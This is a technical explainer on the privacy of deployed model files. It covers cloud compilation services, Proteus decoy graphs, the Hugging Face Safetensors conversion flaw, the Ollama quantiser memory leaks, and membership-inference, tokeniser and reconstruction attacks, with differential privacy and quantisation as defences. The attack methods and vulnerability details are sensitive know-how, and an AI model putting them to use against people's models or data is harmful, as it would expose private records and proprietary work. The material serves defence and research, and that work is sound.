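Qualcomm states that only the developer and the people they add to their organisation on AI Hub can access the developer's models and data. The developer can also share a job, including its model, with outsiders or with Qualcomm's support staff. The compiled files typically carry the same licence as the uploaded model, so the developer keeps the right to distribute them. Qualcomm's FAQ doesn't say how long the company keeps models or test data, or who runs the "multiple device farms" it mentions.

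The output format affects who sees the model. If the developer asks for a LiteRT file, the phone does the final compilation for the accelerator, so its owner gets a readable model. If the developer asks for what Qualcomm calls a context binary, AI Hub does that compilation in advance and the phone receives a chip-specific file. A developer who picks the context binary to keep the model from users still shows the original to Qualcomm, unless they build the file themselves with Qualcomm's development kit.

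NVIDIA explains that even its weight-stripped engines, which omit most of the trained weights, must be built with the real weights, because the build program uses them to decide how to optimise the engine. In TensorRT 10.0, the app must later supply exactly the same weights, so a developer can't build the engine with random numbers and add the real ones on their own machine. The same presumably applies to TensorRT Cloud, a hosted service that builds such engines from ONNX models. It was in early access for selected partners when NVIDIA described it, and the description doesn't cover how long NVIDIA keeps the models.

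### Hiding a graph among decoys

Gao and colleagues designed Proteus to let a service optimise a network without learning its architecture. Most graph optimisations change only an operator and its neighbours, so the service can work on small pieces of the graph separately.

1. **Cutting.** Proteus merges randomly chosen neighbouring operators into groups until n groups remain. It repeats this several times and keeps the division with the most equal sizes. A large piece would reveal too much, and a small one would leave little to optimise.
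2. **Adding decoys.** For each real piece, Proteus generates k artificial ones. A neural network proposes their shapes, and Proteus selects shapes that resemble the real piece in size and connections. It varies where the real piece falls within the range, so an attacker can't just pick the most average one. A constraint solver then fills in operators that fit together, and Proteus keeps the combinations that are most typical of real networks, such as a convolution followed by an activation.
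3. **Optimising.** The service optimises all n(k + 1) pieces without knowing which are real.
4. **Reassembling.** The owner, who kept a record of the real pieces and their connections, joins the optimised versions and discards the rest.

Suppose the owner of a network with 24 operators cuts it into three pieces of eight and hides each piece among four decoys of the same size. The service then receives 15 pieces with 120 operators in total. An attacker has to pick the real piece from five candidates three times, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible networks. Hiding the uncut network among four complete decoys would also give the service 120 operators, but there would be only five possible networks.

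In general there are (k + 1)ⁿ possibilities. An attacker who can recognise some of the decoys has fewer to consider. If β is the share of decoys that the attacker rules out, the number left is about

(1 + (1 − β)k)ⁿ

If the attacker rules out half the decoys in the small case, (1 + 0.5 × 4)³ = 27 networks remain. The true network is among them only if the attacker has not discarded a real piece.

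### How well the decoys work

Gao and colleagues simulated an attacker by training a classifier to distinguish real pieces from decoys. For each protected model, they trained the classifier on the other models and gave it the strictest cut-off that would not discard any real piece. An actual attacker would have trouble finding this cut-off. Each real piece had 20 decoys. The table shows five of the nine models.

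| Model | Type | Pieces | Decoys ruled out | Possible architectures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Image | 19 | 22.9% | 1.23 × 10²³ |
| DenseNet | Image | 19 | 33.8% | 8.33 × 10²¹ |
| ResNet | Image | 10 | 45.1% | 6.12 × 10¹⁰ |
| XLM | Language | 25 | 90.6% | 2.99 × 10¹¹ |
| BERT | Language | 16 | 91.0% | 1.37 × 10⁷ |

The paper's abstract mentions up to 10³² possible architectures, but the highest figure among these nine models is 10²³, for Inception. The protection was much weaker for language models. For BERT, the classifier reduced 21¹⁶ possibilities (more than 10²¹) to about 14 million.

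The decoys needed realistic operators. When the researchers kept the generated shapes but chose operators at random, the classifier narrowed the possibilities to one candidate for three of the nine models and to three candidates for BERT. People found the realistic decoys harder to spot. Thirteen machine-learning researchers from the main author's institution judged 20 pieces, half of them real, and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

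These large numbers count complete architectures, but an attacker may want only part of one. In one case study, Gao and colleagues protected SEResNet, which differs from ResNet mainly in one added type of block. They cut it into 83 pieces and calculated that about 10⁸⁷ candidates remained. But someone who only wants to learn about the new block needs to find just one piece that contains it, and each real piece has only 20 decoys. Copies of the block in other pieces might give further clues.

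The classifier also judged each piece alone. An attacker might be able to exclude more combinations by checking whether each piece's output fits the next piece's input. The researchers don't report such a test, so the figures measure resistance to one attack and don't guarantee the same resistance to others.

### What Proteus costs in speed

Cutting the graph prevents some optimisations. If a convolution ends up in one piece and the addition after it in another, the service can't fuse them. With ONNX Runtime, models optimised through Proteus ran about 8% slower on average than models optimised whole, and 12% slower at worst. With Hidet, a research compiler, the average slowdown was about 2%. Larger pieces reduce the slowdown but give an attacker fewer chances to make a mistake, so Proteus uses 8 to 16 operators per piece as a compromise.

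The decoys also give the service more work. Optimising a test model with Hidet took 6 seconds on average and 22 seconds at most. Gao and colleagues estimate that 50 decoys for every real piece would raise this to about 5 minutes on average and up to 18. That is acceptable for an automatic compiler, but they concede that the extra work would be prohibitive if engineers had to optimise each piece by hand. Proteus is therefore least suitable for customers who want an outside company's engineers to optimise their models manually.

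### What happens to the weights

Proteus protects only the architecture, and Gao and colleagues don't explain how an owner should handle the weights. Sending them would reveal the real pieces' trained weights and require equally convincing weights for the decoys. Trained weights usually have patterns that random numbers lack, so poorly chosen decoy weights could let the attacker identify the real pieces.

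Withholding the weights from the service limits what it can do. In the small sensor network, the service could fuse the ReLU into the first layer, because that depends only on the operators. It could not fold the batch normalisation, which requires multiplying −0.40 by 2 to get −0.80. The owner would have to do that calculation before or after the service's work. The service also could not test the model's accuracy, because the model's outputs depend on the weights.

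Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, has the opposite limitation. Gao and colleagues note that it could hide the weights during optimisation but would leave the operators and their connections visible. They don't test the two methods together.

### The Safetensors conversion service

A trustworthy company can still expose models if its conversion software has a flaw. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported such a flaw in a conversion service on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models. Many models there use PyTorch's older file format, which can contain program code as well as weights. The service converts them to Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face that stores only the weights, and a bot then proposes adding the converted file to the model's repository.

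The conversion service had to open the unsafe files to replace them. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* shows that code hidden in a submitted model could run inside the service. An attacker could have taken the access token of the service's bot and used it to propose changes to any repository under the bot's trusted name. They could also have altered models that other people submitted later. If a user converted a private repository, the attacker could have stolen that user's token and read every private model and dataset the user could access.

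HiddenLayer confirmed on the live service that a submitted model could run code and contact an outside server. It did not take the token, and it used only a replica it had built to test whether changes would affect later users. The report therefore shows that private models were at risk, but it does not show that anyone stole them. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, including some to Google and Microsoft repositories. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the one Google model it discusses.

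HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, but doesn't report whether Hugging Face fixed it. Almost a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors library, had listed the library's PyTorch conversion program as vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### When a quantiser copies memory into the model

Conversion normally writes only the model and its description into the new file. In 2026, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers, that could also copy unrelated memory into the new model. When quantising a model supplied as a GGUF file, versions before 0.17.1 did not properly check the sizes stated in the file, so the quantiser could read past the end of the model's data.

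According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the copied memory could include passwords for other services (API keys), the standing instructions given to a model, and the conversations of people using the server at the same time. An attacker could then retrieve the new model, along with the stolen data, without logging in. Neither this record nor the advisory from those who found the flaw lists other models' weights among the exposed data. The weights might also be exposed, though, because The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw as able to leak the program's entire memory.

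*Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026) estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. According to MITRE's record, Ollama accepts only local connections by default, not connections from other computers as *Bleeding Llama* says, but many operators change the setting. A private installation with the default setting was therefore much less exposed than a shared company server.

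Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, and the fix became public on 25 February 2026. The official vulnerability record appeared on 4 May, almost ten weeks later. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, reports that the release was not labelled as a security update, so many operators saw no reason to hurry. When the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw.

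It is less clear whether Ollama has fixed a closely related problem. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April under the number CVE-2026-5757, also describes the quantiser copying memory into a new model. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, could not reach Ollama's developers and knew of no patch. It advised operators to restrict or disable model uploads.

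The February fix adds the kind of size check that CERT/CC found missing, so it may cover both problems, but neither record confirms this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (2026), a ticket for Fedora Linux, still had the status "NEW" in August 2026 and listed no fixed version, possibly only because nobody had updated it.

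## Can training data be recovered from a deployed model file?

Some deployed model files contain training records, or word lists built directly from the training text, which anyone who can read the format can extract. If a file holds only a network's weights, an outsider has to infer what they can about the training records from their effect on the weights.

### Models that store their training records

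A nearest-neighbour classifier has to store its training records because it uses them, instead of weights, to make predictions. To diagnose a new patient, for example, it finds the most similar patients in those records and returns their most common diagnosis. Anyone who copies the model file therefore also copies the training data.

A support vector machine stores some of its records. In its simplest form, it separates two classes with the line that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Suppose a hospital trains one on three patients with two measurements each:

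| Patient | Measurements | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | Healthy |
| B | (3, 3) | Ill |
| C | (5, 4) | Ill |

The widest gap lies between A and B. Patient C is further from the line, so removing C would change nothing. A and B, which fix the position of the line, are the support vectors. The model calculates a score for a new patient x:

score(x) = 0.25 (B · x) − 0.25 (A · x) − 2

The dot means multiplying matching measurements and adding the products. A positive score means "ill". For a patient with measurements (2, 3), the score is 0.25 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 − 2 = 0.5. The formula uses the measurements of A and B, so the file contains exact copies of two of the three patients' records. The ONNX format stores them in a field called support_vectors.

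When the boundary is a straight line, the developer can avoid this by doing part of the sum in advance. The two records combine into the weights 0.25 × (3, 3) − 0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), and the score for (2, 3) is still 0.5. An outsider can't recover the patients' measurements from these weights, because measurements of (0, 2) and (2, 4) would have produced the same weights. But many support vector machines use curved boundaries, which they get by replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity. The records usually can't be combined then, so they have to stay in the file.

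Decision trees can reveal individuals through stored record counts. A tree stores a series of questions, such as whether the first measurement is below 2, and some software also stores how many training records reached each end point. A count of 1 means that the answers leading there describe a single person in the training data. Classification doesn't require these counts or any sample records left in the package for testing, so the developer can delete both before shipping.

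### What a tokeniser reveals about its text

A language model's file usually includes a tokeniser, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the network processes. Conversion has to preserve the tokeniser's behaviour, or the network would receive the wrong input. Findings about published tokenisers therefore generally also apply to converted files.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Starting from single bytes, the algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text and merges it into a new token. It then recounts and merges again until the vocabulary is large enough. Many tokenisers also keep a merge list, which records the merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this order to estimate what kinds of text the sample contained.

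Suppose a sample contains only English and program code, and these are the frequencies of three pairs:

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolon, new line | 0 | 20 |
| t, h | 30 | 5 |
| i, n | 20 | 8 |

The first merge in the list is the semicolon with the new line, and the second is "th". Let a be the share of English. Because the semicolon pair was more frequent than "th", 20(1 − a) ≥ 30a + 5(1 − a), so English makes up at most 33%. Because "th" was more frequent than "in", 30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 8(1 − a), so English makes up at least 23%. A real merge list provides thousands of such comparisons. Hayase and colleagues look for the mixture that violates them least, since their text samples only approximate the original text.

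In tests on tokenisers trained on known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error in the estimated proportions was about 0.015 percentage points (converted from the paper's squared errors). The error rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers estimated the frequencies from Wikipedia but the tokenisers had been trained on general web pages. Types of English text share most of their words, so they are harder to separate than languages.

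Hayase and colleagues estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokeniser, and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. A tokeniser's training text may differ from the network's. For Meta's first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokeniser's text, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the network's training data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokeniser from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect text that OpenAI chose.

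Single tokens can also reveal what a tokenizer was trained on. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o's tokens with more than two Chinese characters. The team's experts classed 46.6% of them as undesirable, uncommon or useless, mostly names and slogans from gambling and adult websites. A phrase becomes a token only if it is frequent in the tokenizer's training sample, so that sample must have contained many such pages.

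### Testing whether a website was in the tokeniser's text

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokeniser's vocabulary could show that a particular website had been in its training sample. They trained tokenisers on half of 4,133 websites and tried to tell the two halves apart. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack identified 34.61% of the included sites while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised the share of included sites identified to 36.8%.

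Both attacks rely on rare tokens. A rare string may be frequent enough to enter the vocabulary only because one site repeats it, so finding it there is evidence that the site was in the sample, whereas a common word would be there either way. The attacker trains other tokenisers on similar text to judge which tokens are rare. Tong and colleagues used 96 tokenisers for this, and Jain and colleagues used at most 20.

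Tong and colleagues had to train the target tokenisers themselves to know which websites were in the training data, but they also found distinctive tokens in commercial tokenisers, such as "davidjl" in OpenAI's, which comes from a Reddit user's data. The websites in the tests averaged about 400 pages, and larger sites were easier to detect, so the results don't show that the attack would work for a single document.

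The merge order reveals the mixture of text but was useless for recognising websites. One possible defence is to leave out the merge list and split text with the vocabulary alone, for example by always taking the longest token that fits. Sawada and Goyal (2025) propose this method in *Train It and Forget It* and report that it has little effect on an already trained language model. But tokenisers usually number their tokens in merge order, so a developer who wants to hide the order would also have to renumber the tokens, and neither step removes the rare tokens.

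Deleting rare tokens only partly protects the training data. Jain and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random included site above a random excluded one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times reduced the AUC from 0.875 to 0.768 for the largest vocabulary. Raising the limit to 256 removed roughly 115,000 tokens, but the best attack still reached about 0.59. Deleting tokens also makes the tokeniser use more tokens for the same text, so the language model is slower and more expensive to run.

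### Membership inference from a model's answers

Membership inference on the network itself uses differences between a model's behaviour on its training records and its behaviour on new ones. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of error, on the training records. If a model has partly memorised a patient's record, its loss on that record is lower than it would be if the record had not been in the training data.

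A low loss alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because some records are easy for any model to predict. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) therefore estimates what the loss on the record would be with and without it in the training data. The attacker trains many shadow models on similar data and includes the record for half of them. Suppose the losses are around 0.2 with the record and around 1.0 without it. If the target model's loss is 0.25, the record was probably in its training data. If the shadow models' losses were around 0.2 and 0.22, a loss of 0.25 would be very weak evidence.

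Researchers now usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because average accuracy can hide a serious leak. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. For example, an attack tested on 1,000 training records and 1,000 others might identify 100 training records with one false alarm and guess at random on the rest. Its accuracy would be only about 52.5%, but it would expose 100 people almost with certainty.

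In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers with LiRA and 64 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified up to 37.65% of the training images in a dataset with 100 classes and 53.04% in one with 200 classes. It was least successful on the dataset with 10 classes.

These are high rates, but the attacker had several advantages. The shadow models used the same training method as the target and data from the same source, and the target had been trained on each image 100 times. A positive result is also less reliable when few of the candidates were in the training data. If an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, an attack with a true positive rate of 37.65% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly identify about 38 people and wrongly flag about 100.

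Membership inference works much less well on large language models. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which many attacks did little better than guessing. Tong and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the size of the training sets and the few times each text is used in training. Some apparent successes had another cause. For example, if the training texts are older than the comparison texts, an attack can separate them by vocabulary alone, using no information from the model.

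### What access to the weights adds

LiRA needs only the model's outputs. Someone with the file can run the model as many times as they like, and can usually see the exact confidence scores even if the app displays only a label. This is also true of a compiled model, because the attacker can run it without rebuilding the network.

With the weights, the attacker can also inspect the values between layers and calculate how much further training on a record would change each weight. These changes tend to be small for records that the model already fits well.

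It is less clear how much access to the weights improves membership inference. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles et al., 2019) shows that, under certain assumptions about training, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so the weights would add nothing for an attacker who already has exact confidence scores. Real training may not satisfy those assumptions, so the weights could still help in practice.

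### Reconstructing records from the weights

Membership inference requires a record to test, while reconstruction tries to recover records that the attacker doesn't have. Access to the weights can matter most for reconstruction.

In the support vector example, the weights were a sum of two patients' records, each multiplied by a coefficient. Under certain conditions, a similar equation holds for a neural network that separates two classes:

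w = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Here w is the list of all the weights, and n is the number of training records. For each record, y is its class (+1 or −1), λ is a coefficient that is never negative, and g is the gradient, which describes how the network's output for that record would change with each weight. Records far from the boundary, like patient C, have a coefficient of zero, so they contribute nothing to the equation.

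In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim and colleagues started with random images and adjusted them, along with the coefficients, until the right-hand side of the equation matched the known weights. Some of the resulting images were recognisable copies of training images. The networks were small and fully connected, and had been trained on at most a few hundred images until they fitted them almost perfectly.

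The size of the training set matters partly because each weight supplies one equation, while each number in the training data is an unknown. A fully connected network for 32×32 colour images, with two hidden layers of 1,000 values each, has about 4 million weights. Five hundred such images contain about 1.5 million numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights, but its usual training set of 1.28 million photographs contains many thousands of times as many numbers. Its weights can't determine all of those photographs, although a large network may still memorise a few unusual or repeated records.

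Training data can be recovered more directly from language models, because they can generate memorised text. Jain and colleagues cite studies that extracted training passages word for word from GPT-2 and, more recently, from commercial chat models. Text repeated many times in the training data is most likely to be extracted. The attack needs only the model's outputs, so it should work just as well on a converted file that produces the same text as the original. An attacker who has the file also has no provider limiting the number of attempts.

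### Which results come from deployed files?

Few of these results come from converted or compiled networks. The LiRA figures above are for the original, full-precision classifiers, and Haim and colleagues also used unmodified trained weights. The text-extraction studies used original models or online services.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found 17 papers on attacks that met its criteria. Only two were mainly about data privacy. In one, a server inferred whether particular records were in the training data of models that several devices were training together. In the other, attackers rebuilt images from the intermediate values that a device sends to a server. As the review describes them, neither attack started from a converted or compiled file.

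The two experiments described earlier on deployed models give limited evidence. Guyomard and colleagues could not recover typical training pictures from SafetyCore's model. Liu and colleagues obtained recognisable images from a rebuilt ResNet18, but an image typical of a class need not resemble any particular training picture.

A rebuilt model carries the original's privacy risk only to the extent that its weights match the original's. If the copy matches the compiled program almost exactly, it should give nearly the same losses and therefore nearly the same membership-inference results. The approximate copies that Li and colleagues rebuilt from quantised programs could have quite different losses on individual records. For an attack that needs only outputs, the original program would be the better target.

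Reconstruction from weights is more sensitive to conversion. Haim and colleagues use an equation that describes the weights at the end of training. Folding batch normalisation changes those weights, so an attacker would have to undo the folding or derive a new equation.

### Checking a model before release

Hospitals and other owners of sensitive data must decide whether researchers may take away a model trained on that data. Many let approved researchers use de-identified data only inside a trusted research environment, a secure system where staff must check every file before it leaves. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* calls this check disclosure control.

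The existing checks in trusted research environments were not enough for trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains that the checks were designed for tables and graphs, which a person can read. As a result, researchers in some of these environments could train a model but not export it, and others couldn't reproduce their results. The GRAIMATTER project responded with recommendations, which Jefferson, Liley and colleagues (2022) published as *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*.

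Software can now do part of the checking before a model is released. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a package that runs attacks such as LiRA on the model. It emphasises the risk to individual records because average results can hide that risk. Training shadow models for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes checking tree-based models in stages. People still have to interpret the results, which *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes as specialist work.

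The easiest thing to check is the type of model. A nearest-neighbour file contains patients' records, and a checker can tell this from the model type without running a membership test such as LiRA. The checker can reject the file or ask the researcher for a model type that stores no records, then look for leftover samples and counts, and only then test for membership. Passing a membership test shows that the model resisted particular attacks, but a stronger attack may appear after the file is released.

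### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. It requires the training process to produce almost the same range of models whether or not any one record is in the data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

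The probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the first term alone doesn't hold. For membership inference, this gives a simple limit:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can recognise more than about 0.27% of the training records, even with full access to the weights. With ε = 8, the upper bound at that false positive rate is about 298%, so it gives no useful limit. Practical attacks may still recognise far fewer records than the formula allows, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

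Differential privacy protects single records, so the guarantee is much weaker for a person who contributed 20 of them. It also doesn't hide general patterns, such as a link between a measurement and a disease, because the model would learn those without any particular patient's data.

The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates the gradient for each record separately and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The method then sums the gradients and adds random noise before updating the weights. The limit restricts how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution.

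Both steps also remove useful information. Zhang, Qu and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy too great for many practical uses. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on a standard set of small images with ε = 8 and no additional data, while ordinary training reaches about 95%. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained a language model with a billion weights from scratch with ε of at most 2, and compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for information that appears in many sequences.

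If a model was trained with differential privacy, folding, fusing or compiling it can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because these steps don't use the training data again. Quantisation can weaken it if the tool measures typical values by running private training records through the network, because the stored scales then depend on those records in a way that the original guarantee doesn't cover. Developers can avoid this by calibrating with public data.

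## Does quantisation reduce what leaks about training data?

Storing a model at 8 bits does almost nothing to hide its training records, and storing it at 4 bits usually helps only a little. The effect is much larger at 2 bits or less, where many networks also stop working well.

One could reasonably expect rounding to reduce leakage more, because a network that has memorised individual records must hold that detail in its weights, and rounding discards detail. How much it discards depends on the step size. The table shows the small sensor network's score for the readings (1, 1) when a tool rounds only the four folded weights in the first layer.

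| Precision | Step | The four weights after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | – | −0.80, 1.75, 0.523, −0.236 | 1.087 |
| 8 bits | 0.01 | −0.80, 1.75, 0.52, −0.24 | 1.08 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | −0.85, 1.70, 0.51, −0.17 | 0.94 |
| 2 bits | 0.85 | −0.85, 1.70, 0.85, 0 | 1.45 |

Membership inference relies on differences such as a loss of 0.2 on a training record where 1.0 would be normal. A quantisation error of 0.007 can't hide that gap, but an error of 0.36 might. The larger error also makes the model less accurate on new inputs, so the question is whether some level of precision removes the memorised detail while leaving the model accurate enough to use.

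### Pruning and one-bit networks

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) ran an early test in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*. Their attack classed a record as training data if the network's highest confidence score exceeded a threshold. They tried it on networks after pruning, which sets near-zero weights to zero.

Pruning alone lowered the attack's success on all three datasets, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on new data. Developers normally retrain a pruned network to restore its accuracy, and after retraining, the attack worked better than it had on the original network. Duddu and colleagues attribute this to fewer weights having to hold the same information. Retraining also uses the same records again, which could by itself increase leakage. Only very heavy pruning still lowered the risk after retraining, and it also reduced accuracy.

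The researchers then restricted weights and activations (the values passed between layers) to +1 and −1. They call their full method GECKO. It also trains the one-bit network to imitate a full-precision one, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. These are the results for an image classifier called Network in Network, where 50% attack accuracy is guessing:

| Version | Accuracy on new images | Attack accuracy |
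|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 86.16% | 56.69% |
| One bit | 78.74% | 51.76% |
| One bit, trained to imitate ResNet50 | 83.77% | 54.53% |

Imitation recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and more than half of the attack's lost advantage. Privacy and accuracy changed together because both depended on how closely the network fitted its training data. At full precision, AlexNet, another classifier, recognised 97.86% of its training images and 80.34% of new ones. With one bit, it recognised 68.62% and 66.8%, which left little difference for an attacker to use.

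The attack in these tests was simple, and the researchers reported only its average accuracy, which can hide a few badly exposed records.

### What happens between 8 and 4 bits

Fu, Li and Wang (2026) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, with eight attacks and six quantisation methods. Three of the methods round a finished network, and the other three take rounding into account during training so that the network can adapt to it. The researchers applied all six to both weights and activations, at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits.

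For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, quantising to 8 bits had virtually no effect on the attacks. The next table shows the share of training images that two attacks identified at 4 bits while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. RMIA, a relative of LiRA that needs less computation, uses only the network's outputs. WB-P also uses gradients, so it needs the weights.

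| Quantisation method | RMIA | WB-P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.80% | 82.36% |
| PyTorch's standard method | 42.60% | 69.18% |
| AdaRound | 44.30% | 70.05% |
| QDrop | 46.80% | 71.28% |
| HAWQ | 50.10% | 81.21% |
| PACT | 50.70% | 80.74% |
| BSQ | 18.40% | 35.26% |

Five of the six methods left most of the risk in place. BSQ, which pushes individual bits of the weights towards zero during training, cut the risk by more than half. Even in this setting, then, BSQ is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that quantising to 4 to 8 bits largely preserves the risk.

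In the table, access to the weights seems to help an attacker a great deal, although the two attacks also differ in other ways. On a dataset of people's location check-ins, the two attacks identified almost equal shares of the unquantised network's training records, 17.54% and 17.95%.

4-bit quantisation had a stronger effect on MobileNetV2. On a 10-class image dataset, RMIA's average accuracy fell from 77.8% to between 53.4% and 65.8%, depending on the quantisation method. The lower end looks close to guessing, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still identified 4.36% to 6.62% of the training images, compared with 7.84% before quantisation.

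Fu and colleagues traced the difference between the two networks to their outputs. After quantisation to 4 bits, ResNet-18's outputs still showed clearly higher confidence on training images than on others, while MobileNetV2's showed similar confidence on both. Fu and colleagues' claim that this "fully" explains the effect on privacy is too strong. They show it for only two cases, and most of the attacks use these same outputs, so the explanation nearly restates the result.

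At 2 bits, most attacks on ResNet-18 were little better than guessing, but some of the networks had also become little better than guessing at classifying images. With QDrop and HAWQ, accuracy on the training images fell to about 1% for ResNet-18, which had 100 classes, and about 10% for MobileNetV2, which had 10. A network with random outputs reveals nothing through them, but it is too inaccurate to deploy.

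The study measures usefulness by accuracy on the training images. This can overstate how much usefulness is lost by protecting privacy, since a network that no longer memorised individual training images but recognised new ones as well as before would score lower.

### Quantisation combined with other defences

Fu and colleagues also combined quantisation with defences that act during training, including differential privacy and dropout. One output-based attack was right 79.4% of the time against the undefended 4-bit ResNet-18 made with PyTorch's standard method. With defences, the same attack on the same type of model was right between 50.1% and 52.8% of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that the defences add only limited protection to quantised models, but these figures suggest that they add more.

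Quantisation adds little protection once a defence is in place. For example, differential privacy at ε = 5 cut the attack's accuracy to 51.16% at full precision, and quantising to 8 bits lowered it only to 50.85%. The defences also reduced the networks' accuracy on training images, with differential privacy reducing it most. The researchers found the best balance between privacy and accuracy with dropout at a rate of 15%, but dropout gives no guarantee against other attacks. They report only average attack accuracy for combinations of a defence and quantisation.

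### Useful models below 4 bits

*Bits for Privacy* reports a less discouraging result. Zhang and colleagues used LiRA to attack networks at 4, 2 and 1.58 bits. At 1.58 bits, each weight has three possible values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with AdaRound, the share of training images identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 37.65% to 21.96% at 2 bits and 0.31% at 1.58 bits. Accuracy on new images fell much less, from 70.22% at full precision to 62.35% at 1.58 bits.

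At 4 bits, AdaRound did not reduce leakage. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes, the attack identified 7.76% of the training images before AdaRound and 7.90% after it.

Quantisation reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, AdaRound at 1.58 bits reduced accuracy from 58% to 33%. Keeping just the last layer at 8 bits cut the loss to 5.6 points. This increased leakage, but the network still leaked less than one with 2 bits throughout, and it was more accurate. So the number of bits alone doesn't determine the balance between privacy and accuracy.

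Leakage also varied between networks made in the same way. BRECQ, a method that rounds several layers together, gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 1.58 bits, averaging 67.61%. But over 100 runs, the networks fell into two groups, and one leaked far more than the other. A developer who relied on the average could ship a network from the group that leaks more.

The measured leakage also depends on the strength of the attack. One version of LiRA needs less computation and uses shadow models that are never trained on the record in question. Against 2-bit networks on TinyImageNet, this version identified almost none of the training images, while the full version identified 13.11% of them with one quantisation method and 9.83% with another. An attacker might do better by quantising the shadow models in the same way as the target, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers did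 this.

### Ranking quantisers without running an attack

In *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026) consider the best possible attack, because tests that use known attacks can miss a better one. They use a measure called membership inference security, which is 0 if some attack succeeds almost perfectly and 1 if no attack can do better than guessing.

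Quantisation leaves a finite number of models that training can produce. If one of them is clearly better than the rest for the whole population, almost any large sample of records will lead to it, so the model reveals little about which records were in the sample. If several models are nearly as good as each other, a few records can determine which one training produces, and the result reveals something about those records.

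The indicator expresses this as

r = ½ × min (average loss gap)² / (variance of the loss gap)

The loss gap is another model's loss on a record minus the best model's loss on the same record, and the minimum is over all the other models. If the closest other model's loss is 0.04 higher on average and the variance of the gap is 0.04, then r = ½ × 0.0016 / 0.04 = 0.02. If the average gap is 0.08 and the variance is the same, r is 0.08. Under the theorem's assumptions, the remaining insecurity (1 minus the measure above) shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−rn) as the number of records n grows, so a higher r means a safer quantiser.

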